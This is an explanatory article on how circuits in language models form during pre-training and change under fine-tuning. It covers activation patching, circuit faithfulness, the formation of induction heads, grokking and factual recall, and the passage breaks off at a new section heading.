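# How circuits in language models change during pre-training and fine-tuning, and why fine-tuning is studied less

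## Circuits, checkpoints and what fine-tuning might do to a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that carries out one identifiable computation, such as working out which of two people named in a sentence should be named next. Language models acquire their circuits during training. Pre-training, a long first run on general text, turns a network of random numbers into one that can continue almost any passage. Fine-tuning, which consists of shorter runs afterwards, adapts the model to a task or makes it an assistant. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations, began by studying circuits in finished models. Researchers began studying how circuits form, and what fine-tuning then does to them, more recently.

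### How a transformer produces a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each one, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the vector is a running total. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

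Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP. If x is the residual stream entering the layer, the attention heads change it to x′ = x + Attn(x), and the MLP then changes it to x′ + MLP(x′).

Only attention heads move information between positions. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", they have to carry information about the landmark to the last token, "in". A head compares a vector computed at the current position (the query) with vectors computed at that position and the earlier ones (the keys) to get a weight for each position, which determines how much the head attends to it. Two further matrices determine what the head copies from those positions and in what form it writes the copy into the current position's stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it copies. Fine-tuning could therefore change one without changing the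 other.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It maps the vector at that position into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and maps the result back. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes MLP layers as the place where models often transform information and retrieve facts.

A head with identical weights in two versions of a model can still behave differently in each, because its input is the running total of everything the earlier layers added, and those layers may have changed.

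### Circuits, ablation and patching

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) treats the model as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and MLP layers. An edge from one node to a later one represents the contribution of the first node's output to the second node's input. All nodes share one residual stream, so each has an edge to every node downstream. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits and is enough to produce one behaviour. Hanna and colleagues add that it should be the smallest such subgraph, though few studies show that their circuit is. Some researchers also use finer nodes called features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a concept.

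To test whether a component belongs to a circuit, researchers interfere with it and check how the model's output changes. The crudest method is ablation. For example, they replace one component's output with zeros while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", then check whether the logit for "Rome" falls. But zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the signal's usual level, so many studies instead use the component's average output over a set of prompts (mean ablation).

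Even then the result is hard to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that ablating a component harms the answer if the component matters for any aspect of the prompt, such as its being in English, naming a particular landmark or asking for a location. Activation patching isolates one of these. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one component's output with the saved one. The measure is usually the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". If this difference falls, the component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Components that only register that the sentence is in English give the same output in both runs, so swapping them changes nothing. Repeating the swap for every component shows which ones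 matter.

The direction of the swap determines what the experiment tests. Putting Louvre activations into the Colosseum run tests whether a component is necessary for the answer "Rome", while putting Colosseum activations into the Louvre run tests whether it is sufficient to produce that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use toy circuits to show that the two tests can disagree. If a circuit needs both of two heads, restoring only one has no effect, and if either head is enough, breaking only one has no effect. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information is elsewhere in the model, but the toy circuits show that this inference can be wrong.

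The best-known worked example shows the same problem in a real model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences. The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that signal to reduce attention to "John", and the name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it, also take part. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, other heads that normally contribute little took over the copying, so ablation can make an important component look minor. Heimersheim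 and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

Ablation can also make a circuit look more special than it is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports ablations in late checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. Removing the circuit for a multiple-choice task about colours cut accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, but removing randomly chosen components of matched capacity cut it to 38–63%. When the circuits were drawn from the top 10% of components instead of the top 30%, random removal did as much damage as targeted removal. Without such a control, an ablation result is weak evidence of which components a behaviour depends on.

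Testing a connection between components requires a narrower intervention. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, replaces a component's output only where it enters chosen later components. Doing this for tens of thousands of connections takes a lot of compute, and many of the studies that compare circuits across checkpoints instead use EAP-IG, a gradient-based estimate.

### Faithfulness

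Hanna and colleagues test whether a candidate circuit accounts for a behaviour by corrupting every edge outside it. They call the circuit faithful if this leaves the model's performance on the task intact. For example, the prompt "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are", while its corrupted partner, "The key on the cabinet", calls for "is". The model runs on the first prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries the activation from the second. Each node receives the sum, over its incoming edges, of i·z + (1 − i)·z′, where z is the sending node's output in the current run, z′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and i is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 otherwise.

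Faithfulness is (m − b′)/(b − b′), where b is the whole model's performance on clean prompts, b′ is its performance on corrupted prompts, and m is the circuit's performance. If the full model's preference for "are" over "is" measures 0.6 on clean prompts and −0.6 on corrupted ones, a circuit that reaches 0.42 has a faithfulness of 0.85. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and only 1–2% of the edges.

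They also found that overlap with a reference circuit is a poor measure of faithfulness. Two methods can each find a circuit with nearly the same nodes as the reference, yet one circuit can still be clearly less faithful than the other. This problem affects comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning, because the easiest result to report is the share of nodes or edges that the two circuits have in common.

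### The stages of training

Pre-training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, so that it predicts each next token in a very large body of text (about 4 trillion tokens for OLMo-2-1B). The result is a base model. Fine-tuning is any further training on narrower data or for a new objective. Post-training is the sequence of fine-tuning stages that turns a base model into an assistant.

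In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies Tulu-3, a public training sequence that uses all three methods. Tulu-3 starts with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B base model and applies SFT on 939,000 examples, then DPO, then RL with rewards for verifiably correct answers.

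Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way of fine-tuning a model with less memory and compute. It leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. The model's circuits can still change, because the added matrices change what its components compute.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Any claim about how a circuit changed requires running the same tests on at least two checkpoints.

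### Four things that could happen to a circuit

Fine-tuning could strengthen a circuit, so that the same nodes and edges perform the task as before, but better. In that case, the base model's circuit should remain faithful when run inside the fine-tuned model. Patching the output of a circuit component from the fine-tuned model into the base model on the same prompt should also improve the base model's performance.

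A smaller circuit is a weaker sign that fine-tuning has strengthened the existing one. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, a standard search found circuits about half as large as those in the original model. In 23 of 32 test settings, the effect was also concentrated on fewer edges. Unless the remaining edges belonged to the old circuit, these results fit equally well with a model that has moved the computation to a different, smaller set of edges.

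Rewiring keeps a circuit's nodes but changes the connections between them, so the base and fine-tuned circuits share most of their nodes but far fewer of their edges. The base circuit's edges are no longer enough to reproduce the behavior in the fine-tuned model, but the same nodes connected by different edges are. Path patching can show which connection changed, for example that a head now depends on a different earlier head.

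A bypass leaves the old circuit intact but routes the output around it. Identifying one takes two observations. Ablating the old circuit in the fine-tuned model barely affects its current behaviour, and a small intervention, such as restoring the circuit's former inputs, brings the old behaviour back. The first observation alone can't distinguish a bypassed circuit from a deleted one. Gupta and colleagues list earlier work reporting that DPO routes around an ability and leaves it intact, and other work in which fine-tuning acts as a thin wrapper around existing abilities. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how a smaller text model chooses between labelled options, similarly sorts the earlier literature into strengthening, wrapping and bypassing. This section groups wrappers with bypasses because in both, a small addition controls whether an intact mechanism affects the output.

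Finally, fine-tuning could build a new circuit. Components that previously had no causal role in the behaviour would become necessary for it, and no adjustment to the connections in the base model's circuit would make that circuit faithful in the fine-tuned model. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) makes this kind of claim about the Mary-and-John task in Mistral-7B. Its method predicts the circuit the model will have after fine-tuning, and the predicted circuit has more intermediate nodes than the base model's. The paper treats the additional mechanisms as absent from the base model, which had not yet fully learned the task.

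Such claims are the hardest to establish. If the base model fails at a task, it scores nearly the same on clean and corrupted prompts, so the denominator b − b′ is close to zero and there is no meaningful base circuit to compare with. Also, a head that looks new may already have been a backup in the base model, where single-component tests would miss it. Testing for backups requires disabling the base model's main components and then repeating the tests.

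*TuCo* (2025) measures how much fine-tuning contributes to an answer without identifying any circuits. It starts from an idealised picture in which a fine-tuned model contains all the old circuits plus a set of new ones. If that picture is right, subtracting the pre-trained layer's output from the fine-tuned layer's output on the same input gives the new circuits' contribution. The measure works even if the picture is wrong, but it cannot support the picture, because an old circuit that had grown stronger would also produce a difference.

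In January 2023 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and co-author of two of the works above, guessed that fine-tuning mostly involves "rewiring and upweighting vs downweighting circuits that already exist", and seldom builds new ones. This seems somewhat plausible, since fine-tuning usually uses far less data than pre-training and starts from a model that already has many usable parts. A bypass is compatible with the guess as long as it runs through existing components. Clear cases of fine-tuned models that depend on mechanisms with no role in the base model would count against it, but one case would not be enough, because the guess is only about what fine-tuning mostly does.

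### Three ways to study the change

The simplest design compares a checkpoint from before fine-tuning with one from after. This can show that a circuit is stronger, is rewired or is no longer used at the end, but not when the change happened or, if training had several stages, which stage caused it.

A stage-by-stage design compares the checkpoints that developers release at the end of each training stage. Gupta and colleagues apply this design to Tulu-3 and the OLMo-2 models. Among other comparisons, they compare each DPO checkpoint with the RL checkpoint trained from it, so they can attribute a difference to the RL stage. They could not do this if they compared only the base model with the finished assistant. The design does not show what happened within a stage, because it uses only the checkpoints from the end of each one.

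The third design follows a circuit through a dense series of checkpoints from a single run. For student projects of this type, Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, recommends 8 to 15 checkpoints, spaced logarithmically so that more fall early. It describes fine-tuning an existing model as faster and cheaper than pre-training one from scratch. A series shows the order of events, including whether a circuit changes before the behaviour does or at the same time.

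Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can also be misleading. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) further trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on text resembling its pre-training data, a borderline case of fine-tuning, and extracted the circuits for factual recall after each epoch (one pass through the data). The makeup of the circuits changed rapidly, and their performance rose and fell from epoch to epoch. In the LoRA run, the model's factual performance peaked at epoch 7 of 10, which the first and last checkpoints alone would not have shown. The circuit extracted at that epoch had lost performance by the end of the run.

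## Induction heads during pre-training

Induction heads are a good first example of circuit formation because their function is simple and they form early. Researchers can reproduce the process in small models with little compute and interfere with it during training.

### How two heads continue a repeated pattern

Suppose a model reads the tokens A B C A B and must predict the next one. If the sequence is repeating, the next token is C. Two attention heads in different layers can together make this prediction, even if A, B and C never occurred together in the training data.

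The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the token just before and copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. The stream at the third position then encodes both the current token, C, and the previous token, B. The head in the later layer is the induction head. At the final B, its query matches any position whose preceding token was B. The third position matches, so the head attends there and copies C, raising C's logit.

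Without the previous-token head, the key at the third position would contain only C, which doesn't match B. A standard one-layer transformer can't form induction heads because all its heads read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so none can use another's output.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of itself. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on memorised phrases. The usual measure is the prefix-matching score, the average share of a head's attention that goes to the correct earlier position.

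Heads that meet this definition can do more than literal copying. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 on random tokens. When the text gave the same sentence in English, French and German, this head attended to the corresponding words in an earlier version of the sentence.

### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues examined saved snapshots of 34 transformers to test whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input without changing its weights. Their in-context learning score is the model's loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The subtraction removes most of the effect of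 the model's general skill at predicting text and leaves what it gains from the extra context.

In models with more than one layer, this gain was below 0.15 nats early in training, then rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The rise happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, about 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a small bump, the only part of the curve where its fall didn't steadily slow. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

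The models' errors changed too. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", a mistake an induction head would cause, because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

A phase transition is a marked change in a model's behaviour or internals within a short stretch of training. Some apparent transitions result from the choice of measure. For example, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, point out that a model could move the correct token from last place among 50,257 candidates to second place without any gain in accuracy. But in their 125-million-parameter model, the correct token's average rank, the prefix-matching score and a head's contribution to the correct logit all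 changed abruptly at about the same time, and accuracy rose shortly afterwards. The use of an all-or-nothing measure such as accuracy therefore doesn't explain the abruptness here.

The timing alone is weak evidence that induction heads cause the gain in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might develop a general ability to combine heads across layers at this point, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so the two changes could coincide less closely than they appear to. The mechanism behind the score could change afterwards even if the score stays constant.

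### Changing when the heads form

Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In a model with "smeared keys", each head's key at position j is a mixture of the keys at that position and the one before:

k_j ← σ(α)·k_j + (1 − σ(α))·k_{j−1}

Here α is a number that each head learns, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The mixture supplies the information that a previous-token head would otherwise provide, so one layer is enough for induction.

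With smeared keys, one-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it earlier than they did without smeared keys. The first result is expected if induction heads produce the jump, and the second is plausible.

Ablating an induction head in the finished model shows that the model needs the head, but the ability could have begun in other components and moved to the induction heads later. Barez and colleagues give this as a reason to intervene while a circuit is forming. If researchers change how easily the circuit can form and the ability changes too, this is evidence about where the ability came from.

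Olsson and colleagues rate ablation as their strongest evidence for small models and the smeared-key result as only medium evidence. That ranking seems right to me, because smeared keys give every head direct access to the previous token, which could help with more than induction. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning in snapshots from the start of the transition to the end of training. It is therefore unlikely that other components produced in-context learning in those models at first and induction heads took over only late in training. They did not run ablations on their full-scale models.

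More recent ablations extend the result to somewhat larger models, though only on one type of task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled all induction heads in three trained models while they predicted synthetic token sequences. The 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so it had some other way to do part of the task. Disabling the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

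### Why the change is sharp

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened on activations during training to find out why induction heads form so suddenly. They trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on short sequences of handwritten characters and labels. Each sequence contained two labelled characters and then a third that matched one of them, and the model had to output the matching label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising them didn't help. The model first plateaued at 50% accuracy while it guessed between the two labels in the sequence. Then its loss dropped suddenly, its accuracy rose to almost 100%, and induction heads formed.

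Their method, clamping, fixes part of the computation from the first training step, as if the model had already learned it, and trains the rest as usual. A toy example shows why this is informative. Suppose three numbers a, b and c have to multiply to a target t, and the loss is ½(t − abc)². Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to (t − abc)·bc. If all three numbers start at 0.01, bc is 0.0001 and a barely moves. The same is true of b and c, so the loss stays flat for a long time. As each number grows, it speeds up the growth of the others, and the loss then drops quickly. But if the experimenter fixes b and c at their final values, a approaches its final value along a smooth curve with no plateau.

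Singh and colleagues looked for parts of the induction circuit that behave like a, b and c:

- With nothing clamped, the sharp change took about 200,000 training iterations.
- When they clamped only the previous-token head's attention pattern, the change looked much the same.
- When they clamped everything the previous-token head does, the change was still there but took only about 75,000 iterations.
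- When they clamped the whole matching operation and left only copying to learn, the loss fell smoothly.
- When they clamped copying and left matching to learn, a short plateau and a quick drop remained. Clamping the previous-token computation as well made the curve nearly smooth.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the circuit has three parts: passing on the previous token, matching the query to the right position, and copying the label. The model learns each part smoothly if the other two are already in place. When all three have to develop together, each is of little use without the others, so the loss plateaus and then drops sharply. When the researchers used more labels, copying took much longer to learn and delayed the whole transition, although earlier work had mostly assumed that copying was easy. Using more kinds of character delayed matching instead.

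Barez and colleagues summarise this paper differently, attributing the sharp change to many heads whose contributions add up. The contributions do add up. The strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, as did the other heads together without it, and ablating any single weaker head had almost no effect. But when Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one active head in the second layer, the change was still sharp, so adding up many heads can't explain the sharpness. The interaction between the three parts is a better explanation.

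Simpler strategies may also prolong the plateau. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences in which each token's probability depends on the one before. The models first gave every token equal probability, then relied on each token's frequency in the sequence, and finally switched rapidly to the correct statistics for pairs of tokens. The researchers found evidence that the simpler solution delayed the correct one.

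### Progress measures and grokking

A progress measure is a number computed from a model's internals that tracks a mechanism as it forms, ideally before the model's behaviour changes. A common one for induction heads is a head's attention to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one.

The clearest demonstration of progress measures comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but begins to generalise to new ones only after much more training. Barez and colleagues describe the standard case, modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. The network trains on some pairs of numbers and is tested on pairs it has never seen. Its training accuracy is soon perfect, but its test accuracy stays near chance for many steps and then rises sharply.

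In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out that such a network had learned to add using trigonometric identities. If each number corresponds to an angle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the sum wraps around after a full turn, as on a clock. The identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y gives the cosine of the combined angle from the sines and cosines of the separate angles. Because researchers know the finished algorithm, they can measure how much of it is already present at earlier checkpoints.

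These measures show that the general solution grows gradually during the plateau, while the network still relies on memorised answers. Test accuracy jumps when the general circuit is complete and training removes the memorising components.

Similarly, Barez and colleagues report that in masked language models, which fill in blanks, attention heads began to follow grammatical relations before scores on a grammar test improved. Suppressing this attention structure delayed the improvement.

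Researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism, so the measures can't detect a circuit that nobody has identified. The measures are also correlational. For example, the previous-token attention pattern is a popular progress measure for induction heads, yet supplying a perfect pattern from the start hardly changed the course of learning in Singh and colleagues' clamping experiment. Results from grokking may also not carry over to pre-training, because grokking experiments typically train on a small dataset many times over. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the quantitative conclusions of these experiments hold for large language models.

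### Detecting stages without knowing the circuit

The local learning coefficient (LLC) requires no prior knowledge of a circuit. It measures how freely the weights can vary around a trained solution without making the loss much worse. The nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the current loss form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the LLC.

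For example, if a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x² + y², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is x², the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. The value is lower because y has no effect on the loss. When a model forms a circuit, weights that used to make little difference may start to matter, and the LLC should then change. Real models have too many weights for a direct calculation, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weight settings near the current one.

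Barez and colleagues report that Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC throughout the training of transformers. Its curve changed direction at the same time as known developmental events, including the formation of structures in the model. Wang and colleagues (2025; a different Wang from the one behind the Mary-and-John circuit) refined the method to calculate the LLC for one attention head at a time. In a two-layer model, heads with similar functions had similar curves, and the method led to a previously undocumented circuit for common groups of tokens that need not be adjacent. This is useful evidence that the LLC can help find something new, but the refined method takes a lot of computation, and researchers have applied it only to toy models.

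So far, researchers have mainly computed the LLC curve after training, found where it bends, and matched the bends to events they knew about from other measurements. According to Barez and colleagues, no one has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. A bend also doesn't identify the circuit responsible, so researchers still need ablation or patching to find it.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses a two-dimensional map of tokens from a two-layer model to track how the induction circuit develops. As the circuit forms, the map thickens in one direction, and tokens that complete a repeated pattern separate from the others.

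### Predicting when induction heads form

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that research on training should predict what models will learn, not only describe it afterwards. Aoyama and colleagues have a formula that could make such predictions for induction heads. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch with different batch sizes (the number of text sequences per weight update) and context sizes (the number of tokens per sequence). They also analysed models of up to 7 billion parameters from Pythia, an existing family with public checkpoints.

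The number of updates before induction heads begin to form is approximately

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the batch size and C is the context size. Model size made no significant difference. Multiplying U by the number of tokens per update, B·C, gives the number of training tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, for instance, the formula gives about 2,800 updates and 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences per update, it gives only about 780 updates but roughly 410 million tokens. A larger batch therefore brings induction heads forward in updates but delays them in tokens. This suggests that the window of 2.5–5 billion tokens in Olsson and colleagues' models depended on their training settings and isn't a general fact about language models.

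The predicted and observed token counts at which induction heads formed had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The fit is close, but it was measured on runs in which the heads had already formed. When Aoyama and colleagues checked other random seeds, they refitted the formula for each one. A stronger test would be to publish a prediction for an untried combination of batch and context size before training the model.

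The training text also has to contain enough repetition. Using artificial text based on natural word-pair statistics, Aoyama and colleagues varied frequency, which is how often a token A returns after an earlier A B, and reliability, which is how often B then follows again. When A's return accounted for 10% of tokens, induction heads formed if reliability was at least 30%. At 10% reliability, they never formed, even at the highest frequency tested. This makes sense because copying B is usually wrong when B rarely follows A again. In natural text, more repetition made the heads form faster once they had started forming, but it didn't significantly change when they started.

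*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports another result that seems to conflict with the formula. It found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, whereas Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads emerge after fewer updates when contexts are longer. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Muşat and colleagues used a minimal task and a modified transformer, whose training they could analyse mathematically. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with an associative-recall experiment and suggest that longer contexts provide more tokens and more repetitions per update, but also make the right earlier token harder to find. In ordinary language modelling, the first effect seems to be stronger.

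### What happens after the heads have formed

A model can keep its ability to continue repeated patterns while the heads responsible for it change. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) searched for induction heads separately at each checkpoint of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Most of the final induction heads had appeared within about the first 1% of training, but some of the strongest early heads later stopped acting as induction heads. The two most selective early heads in OLMoE fell from selectivity scores of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. A study that only traces the final model's induction heads backwards would miss these heads.

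Some induction heads seem to become function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tracked both types of head through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off or declining slightly. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training.

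Yin and Steinhardt conclude that function-vector heads evolve from induction heads. The scores above are averages over the top 2% of heads at each checkpoint, so they show only the order in which the two types appear. Showing that one turns into the other requires following individual heads. If the conclusion is right, it also qualifies Olsson and colleagues' account. Olsson and colleagues measure how much a long context helps a model predict ordinary text, while Yin and Steinhardt measure few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, but Barez and colleagues describe function-vector heads as eventually dominating few-shot learning.

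In-context learning can also disappear. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of labelled characters, but this time each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could copy the label from the sequence or memorise it. To test for copying, they gave the characters new labels that the model could learn only from the sequence. Accuracy on this test rose and then declined while the training loss kept falling. Earlier researchers had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, whereas most of these runs lasted 50 million.

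This is almost the reverse of grokking, because the model replaces a general solution with a memorised one. Making the model deeper didn't reliably prevent the fading, but L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, seemed to. It isn't clear how much this matters for real language models. The fading slowed when there were more classes of character to memorise, and natural text contains an enormous number of patterns. In Olsson and colleagues' language models, the in-context learning score stayed roughly constant after the transition.

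Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined what happens to the induction heads when copying fades. Their two-layer model ended up with a strategy that used both memory and context. It had memorized which label belonged to the character, and it located that label anywhere in the sequence and copied it.

They found where the change happened by exchanging weights between checkpoints. Replacing the second layer of earlier checkpoints with its final version made little difference after the initial transition, so the induction heads in that layer had barely changed since then. But fixing the first layer at its weights from a particular checkpoint stopped the model's behaviour from changing after that point. The first-layer heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own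 position. The induction heads still copied labels, but their new inputs changed how they selected which label to copy.

All of these studies of how induction heads form and change follow models through their original training, so they don't show whether fine-tuning preserves the heads, redirects them or replaces them. Researchers could test this with the same experiment, by exchanging layers between a base model and its fine-tuned version and checking which exchange restores the old behaviour.

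## Factual recall during pre-training and later training

To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model needs a fact stored in its weights and a circuit that carries the fact to the last token, whereas it can continue a repeated pattern using only information from the prompt. Training can change the stored facts and the circuit separately, and some studies that seem to disagree measured the facts in one case and the circuit in the other.

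### How a model recalls a fact

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, summarise the mechanism that earlier researchers found in trained models:

1. Early attention heads gather the tokens of the name at its last token, "Tower". This is the first position from which a head can see the whole name.
2. MLP layers read the vector at "Tower" and add what the model knows about the subject, such as its city, its country and its builder.
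3. At the last token, "in", later attention heads attend to "Tower" and copy the attribute the prompt asks for, which raises the logit for "Paris".

*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (Ou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of heads in the third step by what they attend to. Mover heads attend to the subject and extract its attributes. Relation heads attend to words such as "is in" and promote many answers of the right type, and mixture heads do both.

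The idea that MLP layers store facts goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva and colleagues, 2021). Ignoring constant terms, an MLP layer's output is

MLP(x) = Σ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

where x is the vector at the current position, f is the nonlinear function, and the sum runs over the layer's neurons. Each neuron has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. If x resembles the key, f(kᵢ · x) is large and the layer adds a large multiple of the value to the residual stream. A key that matches the vector at "Tower" could have a value that later heads convert into a higher logit for "Paris".

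In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a model stores a fact. They ran the model on a prompt and saved its activations, ran it again with random noise added to the subject's token vectors so that it no longer gave the answer, and then restored one saved activation at a time. Restoring MLP activations in the middle layers, at the subject's last token, did much to recover the answer. They then changed the weights of one of these MLP layers to make the model give a different answer.

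The success of these edits is weaker evidence than it first seemed that tracing had found where the model stores the fact. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing results don't predict which layer is best to edit, and that edits can work well in layers where tracing finds little. This is possible because all layers add to the same residual stream, so a changed layer can override a fact that another layer supplies. A causal-tracing map therefore shows where information about a fact affects the answer, but not necessarily which weights further training would have to change.

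### The plateau before a model learns facts

It's hard to know how often a fact appears in natural training text, and in what wording. Zucchet and colleagues therefore trained an 8-layer transformer with 44 million parameters, not counting its token vectors, on biographies of invented people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, company and current location. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, the researchers used 20 of these in training and kept the other 5 for testing, so the model couldn't pass just by memorising whole sentences.

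They measured the model's loss on the tokens that state an attribute. A model that has learned which 200 universities occur, but not who attended which, can do no better than assign each a probability of 1/200, which gives a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3 nats. Averaging the corresponding losses over all six attributes gives a "no knowledge" baseline. A loss below this baseline shows that the model has learned something about particular people.

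The model reached the baseline quickly, then stayed there for a long time before it began to learn individual facts. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The same three phases appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network without attention heads.

To find out what changes during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved checkpoints of one model, then trained a second model from the same initial weights. They replaced the second model's attention patterns with those that a saved checkpoint produced on the same text. Patterns from later in the plateau let the second model learn faster, and with patterns from after the plateau, it had no plateau at all. But patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the first model attended mostly to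 the words that indicate the type of attribute, which helps it learn which universities exist but not who attended them. Its attention to the person's name then rose throughout the plateau.

They attribute this to how errors travel backwards through the network. When the model predicts the wrong university for a person, training adjusts the components that contributed to the prediction. If the attention heads at the last token attend to the person's name, the error signal reaches the MLP layers at the name's position, which can then store the right answer. If attention is spread over the whole sentence, most of the signal goes to irrelevant positions. So the circuit for extracting facts has to form, at least roughly, before the MLP layers can store facts efficiently.

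The intervention is strong evidence that attention limits the speed of learning here, but weaker evidence for the three-step circuit, because it replaces the attention patterns of all heads at once. Zucchet and colleagues support the circuit by tracking which tokens the heads attend to, and they acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational and ignores what the heads copy.

There is some evidence for the same order in a larger model. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) reports that early training aimed at a retrieval circuit helped a 350-million-parameter model store knowledge later. But that circuit retrieves associations from earlier in the text, so it isn't exactly the circuit that forms during Zucchet and colleagues' plateau.

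### Why some people should appear more often

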